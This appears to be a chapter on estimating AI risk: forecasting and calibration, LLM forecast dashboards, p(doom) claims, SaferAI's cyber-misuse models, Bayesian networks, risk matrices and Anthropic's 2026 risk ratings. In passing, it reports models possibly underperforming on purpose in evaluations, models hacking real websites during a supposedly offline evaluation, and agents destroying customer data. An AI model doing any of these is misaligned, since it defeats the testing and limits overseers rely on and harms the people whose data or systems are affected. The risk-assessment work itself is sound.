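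Optimism is a particular danger for people who want to release a product. Murphy and Matthews argue that teams have an incentive to describe risks as manageable, because a high rating can delay a launch or require expensive safeguards. They rely mainly on general research into judgement and industrial accidents. They also list costly AI failures, such as a home-pricing algorithm that lost Zillow $304 million, but these failures do not show what the teams had expected.

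AI slowed down the programmers in METR's early-2025 trial. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Because they were judging how useful AI was rather than how dangerous it was, the trial shows only that skilled people can badly misjudge a system they have just used.

AI specialists can also be too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues say that specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. A company that asks only its product team and a government that asks only AI safety researchers could therefore get answers biased in opposite directions.

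*Overconfidence* here means giving ranges that are too narrow. If a person's 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, the facilitator should widen them. The company can check for overconfidence by first asking its experts questions whose answers it can look up, such as how often the old database tool failed last year.

Murphy and Matthews propose 64 observable factors to reduce guessing. Assessors would ask, for example, whether anyone has tested a system for bias or whether its use is new, instead of estimating how likely a bias incident is. Other people can check those answers. But adding them up gives a score, and turning that score into a probability takes further judgement.

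### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is not enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 software updates cause an incident. Anna gives every update a 10% chance. Ben gives 20 of the updates a 50% chance and the rest 0%, and all 10 incidents come from those 20. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts show which updates to check.

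The *Brier score* measures this difference. For each event, it is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Anna scores 0.09, because she scores 0.81 on each of the 10 incidents and 0.01 on each of the 90 harmless updates. Ben scores 0.05, because he scores 0.25 on each of 20 updates and 0 on the other 80.

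The Brier score is much less informative about rare events. If an event's true probability is 1 in 100,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 100 overstates the risk by a factor of a thousand, but on average scores only about 0.0001 worse than one who gives the correct figure. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk and still score very well overall.

### Forecasts by language models

Surveys of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask language models for probabilities, including as part of SaferAI's risk-modelling method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of such forecasts, in September. AIRO launched with four leading models (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro) and takes the median of their answers.

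AIRO's main question, which is similar to the expert panel's, is how likely AI is to be the immediate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Deadline | AIRO, four models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). When each model assumed faster progress, with AI capabilities in March 2027 at the 75th percentile of its own expectations, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. AIRO can repeat all these questions whenever the news changes, which no panel of people could do.

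The best evidence for trusting the models comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. Epoch AI explains that the test uses questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and questions generated from databases such as economic statistics. Nobody knows the answers when the models respond, so the models can't have memorised them. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with the best human forecasters.

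Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024 and that the institute extrapolates statistically from them. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable.

Another problem is that a forecaster could do fairly well on ForecastBench's market questions by staying close to the market price provided. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Dominus (2026) found that, among those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. None beat it after a correction for testing so many forecasters at once, including the superforecasters' median.

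Few questions about AI catastrophes have a price like that, and most will have no answer for decades. Jackson and colleagues add that a model's estimates reflect its training data, which may include the human forecasts that people want to check. They also consider it circular to use AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems. AIRO's figures are useful as another opinion, but ForecastBench provides little evidence that they are more accurate than the panel's for 2050.

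### What the public figures refer to

Journalists often report individual estimates as *p(doom)*, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

In September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These figures add up to 100%, so any middling outcome must count as one or the other. Amodei gave no date, but the Forecasting Research Institute cites the interview as the source for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

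Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote in a September 2026 post that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10% (quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Hubinger was worried about future superintelligence and considered the risk from present models low.

| Source | Probability | Event | Period |
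|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Delphi study, mean | 21.5% | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years to 2030 |
| Expert panel, median | 2% | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people | By 2050 |
| Expert panel, median | 62% | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 |

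The last two rows come from the same panel and have the same deadline, but the answers differ by a factor of about 30 because they concern different events. On the larger event, the language models' median is only three times the experts'. Much of the apparent disagreement among published probabilities could also come from differences in the events being estimated.

Different thresholds and averages also help explain why the Delphi study's 21.5% is so far above the expert panel's 0.3% by 2030. The panel's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's was a million deaths and could also be met by financial loss alone. The Delphi figure is a mean, which a few very worried experts can raise considerably, while the panel's is a median.

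Some of the disagreement is about the risk itself, not just its definition. If AI killed all humans within a decade, more than 10% of people would have died before 2050. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies a probability above 10% on the panel's question, at least five times the median expert's 2%. Amodei's 25% can't be compared this way because it is compatible with almost any probability of extinction up to 25%. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun would probably disagree under any shared definition, since Axios reports 99.99% from Yampolskiy, while LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

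### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on guesses of this kind. Their argument has roughly six steps:

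1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability should be able to justify that probability to people who doubt it.
2. One justification is a record of similar past events, like an insurer's record of fires. No such record exists for extinction by AI.
3. Another is a well-tested theory, like the physics that astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. No such theory exists for AI either.
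4. That leaves personal judgement. Success on ordinary questions doesn't prove skill at forecasting rare catastrophes, and scoring rules barely punish people who exaggerate tiny probabilities.
5. The estimates are probably too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study the danger.
6. Governments should therefore disregard these estimates and prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

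Analysts can divide a catastrophe into parts, some of which they can test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Anyone can check whether AI has passed that test, but how much these abilities would raise the risk is still a matter of judgement.

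The fourth step is the hardest to answer. The 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament cover three years, and they provide little evidence of who can forecast as far ahead as 2100. Forecasters could build a more relevant record with questions more closely related to the danger. For example, the institute's panel has forecast the cybercrime losses the FBI will report for 2031, with a median of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Success on such questions would be moderately encouraging, although it would not test anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

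The fifth step identifies a real bias but doesn't show which way it runs overall, because people who build AI have reasons to play down the danger.

The conclusion is also open to challenge. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for the outcomes that would validate a risk model defeats the model's purpose, which is to help people avoid them. Policies that are worthwhile at any level of risk are a sensible place to start, but some choices, such as whether to pause AI development, depend heavily on how large the risk is. A government that declines to pause because the estimates are unreliable is still acting as if the risk were low enough to accept.

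Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no extinction probability published so far is reliable enough to justify a costly policy by itself. But governments can still use such estimates. A wide range of estimates from informed people is a reason to investigate and prepare, and comparisons between scenarios, such as slow and rapid AI progress, may be more reliable than the probabilities themselves.

Their argument is much weaker against the software company's estimate. The agent will do about 190,000 tasks in its first week. The company should expect about 19 destructive actions in that week if the rate is 1 in 10,000, about two if it is 1 in 100,000, and probably none if it is 1 in a million. If the company's checks catch these actions, it will soon know which of its three experts was closest.

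## Combining the parts into a numerical estimate

The software company's experts put the agent's rate of destructive actions at 1 in 100,000 tasks, with a 90% interval from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. To turn that rate into money, the company also needs to know how often it will fail to recover the data and how much each permanent loss will cost. Suppose it cannot recover the data after 5% of destructive actions, and each of those losses costs $20,000 in compensation and staff time. At 10 million tasks a year:

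yearly loss = rate × 10,000,000 × 5% × $20,000 = rate × $10 billion

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, five of the year's 100 destructive actions cause permanent losses, and the company loses $100,000. At the two ends of the experts' interval, it would lose $10,000 or $1 million.

### Why the mean is so far above the median

The experts think the true rate is as likely to be ten times above their median as ten times below it. A *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the normal distribution, suits this kind of uncertainty. The company can fit one in three steps:

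1. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. On the logarithmic scale, the distance from the median rate to the 95th percentile is ln 10, or 2.303. The standard deviation σ is therefore 2.303 / 1.645, or 1.40.
2. Multiplying every possible rate by $10 billion leaves σ unchanged. The median loss is $100,000 and the 95th percentile is $1 million.
3. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times e^(σ²/2). Here that is $100,000 × e^0.98, or about $266,000.

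| Summary of the yearly loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $10,000 |
| Mode (the peak of the curve) | $14,000 |
| Median | $100,000 |
| Mean | $266,000 |
| 95th percentile | $1 million |

The mean is so high because multiplying the rate by some factor changes the loss by far more dollars than dividing it by the same factor. If the true rate is a tenth of the median, the company loses $90,000 less than the median figure, but if it is ten times the median, the company loses $900,000 more. The worst 5% of possible rates account for about 40% of the mean, although there is a 76% chance that the true figure is below the mean.

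The company should compare the cost of a safeguard with the mean loss, not the median. A safeguard that prevents every loss for $200,000 a year is worth buying based on the mean, even though the median makes it look like a waste of money. But the mean depends more on guesswork, because the experts gave only a median and an interval, which leaves the analyst to choose the shape of the curve beyond the 95th percentile.

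The estimate also uses a cost of $20,000 for every permanent loss. It leaves out the accident in which the agent wipes the main store and the backup, and 5,000 customers lose their records. At $20,000 per customer, that would cost $100 million. Even the placeholder chance of 0.1% a year would add $100,000 to the mean, so the company should estimate this accident separately.

### Monte Carlo simulation

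With one uncertain input, the company only has to multiply. In practice it will be unsure about the other inputs too. Suppose its 90% interval for the unrecovered share is 1% to 25%, and its interval for the cost of each loss is $5,000 to $80,000, with the medians still at 5% and $20,000. *Monte Carlo simulation* combines uncertain inputs by repeated random draws:

1. Draw a random value for each input from its distribution.
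2. Multiply the values to get one possible yearly loss.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 100,000.
4. Calculate the mean, the median and the percentiles of the results.

The median loss stays at about $100,000, but the mean rises to about $610,000 and the 95th percentile to $2.3 million. The mean has more than doubled, even though none of the medians are higher, because the company has acknowledged more uncertainty. The simpler estimate, which treats 5% and $20,000 as known, has too narrow a range, but it is easier to follow and the rest of the example uses it.

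Each simulated loss is the average annual loss for one set of inputs, but actual losses also vary by chance from year to year. If the agent causes an average of five permanent losses a year, and they happen independently, most years will have between two and nine, costing $40,000 to $180,000. An analyst can include this variation by also drawing the year's losses at random for each set of inputs. For the company, this variation matters much less than the uncertainty about the rate.

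### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI uses the same kind of calculation for harms that people cause with the help of AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. *Choose the scenarios.* Analysts list the types of attacker, target and attack, then combine them. Their lists for cyberattacks give 560 combinations. They keep a small set, chosen mainly for being plausible, common in the past or likely to change with AI.
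2. *Break each scenario into parameters.* They keep dividing until an expert could reasonably estimate each part. They stop earlier if good data exist for the whole but not for its pieces.
3. *Estimate the baseline.* They give each parameter a value for a world without AI, using past rates and case studies, and an expert reviews the result.
4. *Choose key risk indicators.* A *key risk indicator* is something measurable that helps estimate a part of the risk nobody can measure directly. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores, which are much cheaper to collect for each new model than the results of trials with people.
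5. *Estimate the uplift.* Using the IDEA protocol, experts say what each parameter would be if a certain benchmark task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Analysts can then look up the parameters for a new model from its score.
6. *Combine the estimates.* A Monte Carlo simulation produces a distribution of yearly harm, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage".

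For deliberate attacks, the parameters fit together in a risk equation:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts because AI could attract new attackers or help existing ones work faster. An attack has several steps, so the probability of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. Experts estimate each chance assuming the attacker has completed the previous step.

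One baseline covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals use software to lock a victim's data until the victim pays. It assumes 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. That comes to 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in damage a year.

To test the expert review in step 3, Murray and colleagues replaced three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario with false values. The reviewer questioned all three, which is mildly encouraging. But they had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, and the reviewer called two of the sets of estimates only "a little high".

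### Results for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Its indicators were two sets of computer security tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

The researchers invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, along with ranges and reasons, for just the ransomware scenario for smaller businesses. SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, puts the cost of estimating one scenario this way at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts.

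In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected yearly damage above the baseline. AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised it further. None of the four factors in the risk equation explained most of the increase across all the scenarios. The simulated experts also covered the ransomware scenario, with these results:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Mode | 95th percentile |
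|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million estimate is close to the $102 million baseline, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the baseline comes from a single multiplication and $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided curve. Such a peak can be far below the mean, as in the software company's estimate, where the peak is $14,000 and the mean is $266,000.

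The human experts expected much larger increases from AI in this scenario, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their probabilities differed from the simulated experts' by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The researchers suspect that all the simulated estimates of total risk may be too low. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that system can also solve all the easier ones.

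In the two exceptions, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowers the mean. If the software company's experts narrowed their interval to between a third of the median and three times it, the mean loss would fall from $266,000 to $125,000 with no change in the median.

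Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with relative and directional questions, such as which risks to tackle first. The two exceptions suggest more caution, because the width of the ranges may partly explain the direction of the result.

### When the parts depend on each other

Multiplying average probabilities gives the right answer only if the parts are independent. Suppose a fifth of the software company's tasks involve messy records. The agent misreads these records more often, and staff take longer to notice the damage. By then the backups may have copied it.

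| | Messy records | Tidy records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 20% | 80% |
| Destructive actions per 100,000 tasks | 4 | 0.25 |
| Share of destructive actions not recovered | 6% | 1% |

Of the 100 destructive actions a year, 80 involve messy records, where recovery is hardest. The estimate is therefore 80 × 6% + 20 × 1%, or five permanent losses a year, which would cost $100,000. An analyst who assumed independence would average the last row over all tasks to get 2% (20% × 6% + 80% × 1%), then multiply by 100 to get two losses, or $40,000. That is too low by a factor of 2.5, even though each of the analyst's averages is correct, because destructive actions involve messy records more often than tasks in general do.

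The uncertainties in the inputs can also be connected. In the simulation with three uncertain inputs, a high draw for one usually came with ordinary draws for the others, so the 95th percentile was only $2.3 million. If one unknown fact, such as how many customers have messy records, could push all three inputs up together, the 95th percentile could be as high as $20 million, the loss when all three inputs are at their own 95th percentiles.

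Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by taking all the parameters in each draw from the same expert. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with a 1% chance of success each, and another expects 100 attackers with a 10% chance. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average of about five successes (the mean of 0.1 and 10). Mixing their answers at random gives about three, because it often pairs one expert's high number of attackers with the other's low chance of success.

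Their method still ignores some obvious connections. An attack that succeeds more often will probably attract more attackers, but the calculation does not link the success rate to the number of attackers. Adding every link would require many more estimates. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters form 45 pairs, and that the estimates needed to connect them may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

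The calculation assumes that benchmark scores are accurate, but testers may fail to bring out a system's full abilities, or the system may deliberately underperform. Either would make the estimates of uplift too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect the probability that scores are too low to matter more than any other parameter once analysts include it.

### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes making dependence central to the model by using a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each variable to those it influences. Each node has a table of its own probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The software company's table describes a small network in which the state of the records influences both the chance of a destructive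 action and the chance of recovery.

The company can use the network to reason backwards from an accident. About 4.8 of the five expected losses a year involve messy records, so after a permanent loss there is a 96% chance that the records were messy. Unlike a single overall failure rate, the network shows that keeping the agent away from messy records would cut the expected loss from $100,000 to $4,000 while giving up a fifth of the agent's work.

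The company can also enter new facts and recalculate. If it learned that 40% of tasks involve messy records, the expected loss would rise to $195,000.

Jackson and colleagues want to use networks to set and monitor risk thresholds. Many AI developers treat a threshold as a yes-or-no question of whether a model has a dangerous capability. In a network, the final node could instead have the states low, medium, high and intolerable, each with a probability that depends on AI capabilities, attackers, defences and safeguards. Officials could see the probability of "intolerable" rising before it reached a limit. They could also vary one node at a time to see which new capability would raise that probability most, or which defence would lower it most. People would still have to decide what counts as intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal rather than a statistical question.

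One argument for using networks to study rare disasters is that analysts can model the conditions for an event that has never happened. Researchers have used networks for ship collisions and for accidents that spread from one part of a chemical plant to another. This is a good reason to draw the network, but analysts still have to fill its tables with probabilities. Where data are absent, those probabilities come from expert judgement, and a tidy diagram can make that easy to forget.

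Networks also have technical limits. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table with 1,024 rows. The arrows cannot form loops, so a standard network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. As attacks change, someone has to revise the network's structure as well as its numbers.

SaferAI's calculation is technically also a Bayesian network, but it omits most of the possible arrows. The two approaches differ mainly in how much dependence between variables the analysts try to include and in the question they want to answer.

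### Comparison with FAIR

Information security specialists already had a method of this kind, *Factor Analysis of Information Risk* (FAIR), which Jackson and colleagues consider the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. An analyst estimates how often a threat acts, the chance that it causes a loss ("vulnerability" in FAIR) and the size of the loss. The analyst expresses each estimate as a distribution and combines them using Monte Carlo simulation.

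| | FAIR | SaferAI's method | Networks for thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Distribution of losses | Distribution of yearly harm for each scenario and level of AI capability | Probability of each level of risk |
| Dependence | Often little or none | Each step depends on the previous step and on a benchmark score | Any links that analysts can estimate, except loops |
| Evidence about AI | No built-in place for it | Benchmark scores, which experts translate into parameters | Tests, incidents, defences and expert opinion |
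| Main weakness for AI | Assumes fairly stable, human attackers | Rests on a judgement about what benchmark scores mean in practice | Needs the most estimates |

SaferAI's risk equation is close to FAIR's but splits the frequency into attackers and attempts. Its main addition is a link from benchmark scores to the equation's parameters, which lets analysts estimate the effect of AI that does not exist yet. This link is the least certain part of the method because there are no data on how solving a security puzzle translates into successful crime.

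The software company's estimate is almost a FAIR analysis. It uses 100 destructive actions, a 5% chance that each causes a permanent loss, and a cost of $20,000. Adding one node for messy records would improve the estimate more than adopting a much larger model would. Analysts have combined FAIR with Bayesian networks before, and Jackson and colleagues cite a version called FAIR-BN.

### The charge of false precision

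One table in SaferAI's cyber study gives yearly damage in the ransomware scenario to a hundredth of a cent, although the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. Rounding would fix the excess precision. A wrong model is a harder problem, because it can make even a rounded figure with a wide range misleading.

In the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter named Fabien objects that if experts agree about each narrow parameter but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. Using a model that the organisers chose then hides that disagreement. The model may also leave out something that would change the answer completely, such as attacks multiplying once they become profitable, or defenders and governments responding strongly once the damage grows. Fabien would show experts the AI system and ask them directly for the total yearly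 damage, so that they could take all of this into account.

SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier, and cites older research in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates. People who answer one broad question may also be imagining different scenarios, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. A single total also doesn't show which part of an attack defenders should work on. But SaferAI concedes that the errors from recombining the parts may cancel out the benefit of separating them.

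It also appeals to the history of nuclear safety. The US nuclear regulator partly rejected the Reactor Safety Study's findings in 1979, but the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident, four years after the study, developed from such events. The example shows that an estimate can identify important sources of risk even when its totals are unreliable. It is weaker support for models of AI risk, because nuclear engineers understood much better how the parts fitted together.

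Another argument for numerical estimates is that events can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues compare a forecast that damage will rise tenfold with a forecast that it will rise "significantly". If damage then stays flat, the first forecast is clearly wrong, but whoever made the second can still argue about what "significantly" meant. But this works only if someone can measure the outcome. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* warns that data on cybercrime are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase due to AI. A tenfold rise would probably be visible, but a 20% rise could be hidden by unreported crimes and changing definitions. SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents.

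Explicit numbers make an argument easier to inspect, as SaferAI says. Anyone who doubts the $102 million baseline can see that it assumes 10 groups and 200 attempts each, and can substitute other figures. But as Fabien points out, this doesn't make the total accurate. The sensible response is to also ask experts to estimate the total, before they see the model's result. SaferAI says it would like to do this but has lacked the time and money.

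The software company can do it in an afternoon. If its three experts, without seeing the calculation, say they expect the agent to cost $2 million a year, they are probably thinking of something the model leaves out. After release, the company can check each part of the estimate separately, using its logs to see how often the agent destroys data, its attempts to restore the data to see how often recovery fails, and its accounts to see what each loss costs.

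## Rating risk in words, grids and structured arguments

The software company could state its yearly loss in dollars because it had an estimate for each part of the calculation. Many assessors have no figures they would defend, so they rate the risk in words. They may use a grid to choose the rating or argue for it claim by claim.

### How a risk matrix works

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood bands on one side, severity bands on the other and a rating in each cell. The assessor picks the two bands that fit a scenario and reads off the rating. The company might draw up this matrix for accidents in one year, measuring severity by the number of customers who lose data.

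| | Minor: under 10 | Moderate: 10 to 999 | Major: 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: 10% or more | Medium | High | High |
| Possible: 1% to under 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare: under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

A team can go through dozens of hazards this way in an afternoon, and nobody needs statistics to take part. Arguing about whether an accident is "rare" or "possible" may also bring out facts that only one person knew.

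The company's three placeholder accidents affect 1, 50 and 5,000 customers, with chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% respectively, and all three are rated medium. A manager who sees only the ratings would treat them alike, even though the last has 50 times the expected harm of the first.

### Cox's objections

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calls this fault "range compression" and shows that a matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. In the simplest matrix, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both scales rates low, and a risk above 0.5 on only one rates medium.

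| | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.49 | 0.49 | Low | 0.24 |
| Risk B | 0.6 | 0.1 | Medium | 0.06 |

The matrix gives risk A a lower rating than risk B, although A has four times the expected harm. A is also the more severe of the two, so the ratings can't be justified by wanting severe accidents to count for more, which is the usual reason for rejecting expected harm as a measure.

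Such reversals can affect whole groups of risks, not just those near a boundary. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, so that likelier accidents are milder. Risks below 0.5 on both scales are rated low, and their likelihood times severity is between 0.125 and 0.141. All the others are rated medium, but their products are below 0.125. Every "low" risk is then worse than every "medium" one, so a manager would do better choosing at random than following the matrix. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". This result is a concern for AI, where small slips are common and disasters are rare.

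Using bands that each cover a factor of ten limits how badly a grid can misrank risks. If the rating depends on the sum of the likelihood and severity band numbers, a risk can still rate one step below another that has only about a tenth of its expected harm, but no larger reversal is possible.

How the analyst divides accidents into scenarios also affects the rating. If the agent has a 1.2% chance of wiping thousands of customers' records, the company's matrix rates that accident high. An analyst who lists it as two scenarios with different causes, each with a 0.6% chance, gets two medium ratings for the same agent. Severity is ambiguous when the damage is uncertain. Two assessors with identical data could disagree about whether an accident that usually affects five customers but occasionally affects 5,000 is minor or major.

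Cox argues that the ratings cannot direct spending on safeguards, and the company's matrix supports his argument. Cutting the chance of a major accident from 1% to 0.9% lowers its rating from high to medium, but cutting it further to 0.001% leaves it at medium, even though the second cut prevents about nine times as much expected harm.

The company can reasonably use a matrix to decide which hazards deserve a closer look, but should not use it to rank them. Anyone who knows enough to place an accident in numerical bands can keep the underlying estimates and multiply them instead.

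### Wide probability bands

An assessor who can't defend a single figure can give a wide range instead, such as "between 1% and 10% a year". The range conveys the assessor's uncertainty, but events can still prove it wrong, which isn't possible with an undefined "low".

The band has to be wide enough to reflect the assessor's uncertainty. The company's experts gave a median rate of 1 in 100,000 and a 90% interval that spans a factor of 100. Under the lognormal curve the company fitted earlier, a band spanning a factor of ten around the same median, from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 31,600, would have only a 59% chance of containing the true rate. Assessors should therefore state a confidence level with the band.

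Bands are awkward to combine. If three inputs each have a band that spans a factor of ten, multiplying the low ends and the high ends together gives a range that spans a factor of 1,000. That range is too wide, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the inputs are independent and lognormal and each band is a 90% interval, the 90% interval for the product spans a factor of about 54. It is better to combine the full distributions and turn only the result into a band.

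A band may also include the threshold for a decision. If the company would withdraw the agent at a 5% risk, it can't decide using "1% to 10%" alone. But it can see from that band that the evidence is too weak to answer the question, which it couldn't see from a rating of "low".

### Anthropic's ratings in February and August 2026

Anthropic publishes its overall ratings as words. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic rated four dangers.

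| Danger | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The table gives no probabilities for its ratings. Anthropic did quantify severity for sabotage, saying it was most concerned with sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It described likelihood using two hypothetical situations. Harm on that scale would be "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

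These descriptions are more useful than a bare adjective because a reader can ask which situation a company is closer to. In February the company was somewhere between the two. Claude Opus 4.6, the main model assessed, could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability, and it did some of its work without a human operator. The descriptions don't indicate how likely the harm is at that midpoint.

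A verbal rating can also stay the same when the risk rises. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from misaligned autonomous actions very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026, in its risk assessment for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating stayed at "very low" and only the qualifier changed, although the company thought the risk had risen, so verbal ratings can have the same range compression that Cox described in grids.

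In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for the category now called misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (*Misalignment* means, roughly, that a model acts on aims or tendencies its developer did not want.) SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In three of these, models hacked real websites during an evaluation that was not supposed to have internet access. According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low" and raised the rating mainly because it had become less certain.

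Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a rating. When the software company treated two more of its inputs as uncertain, its estimated mean loss rose from $266,000 to about $610,000, although the median did not change. But a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic's best guess went up or its confidence went down. A band and a separate statement about strength of knowledge would show which.

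The two ratings also describe somewhat different things. February's definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August definition leaves out honest mistakes. The rating rose even though the definition narrowed in this respect. The August assessment also concentrates on two newer models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

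The words are still not tied to numbers. As thezvi points out, no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so the conclusion rests partly on feel. The blogger leans towards "medium" and considers "very low" misleading at best. The ratings cannot show how far apart the two sides are, because both could have the same probability in mind and use different words for it.

The other August ratings have the same problem. According to a report on Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Anthropic also retroactively changed its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

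### How the August assessment divides the risk

The August report uses a more explicit structure for its verbal rating of misalignment risk. It defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from "misaligned computations". A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for the model.

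Anthropic then sorts misalignment by two questions: whether it has reason to think the misalignment exists, and how widely the misalignment shows itself. *Pervasive* misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so testers would expect to run into it. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. This gives three types to assess, and the risk from each is a product:

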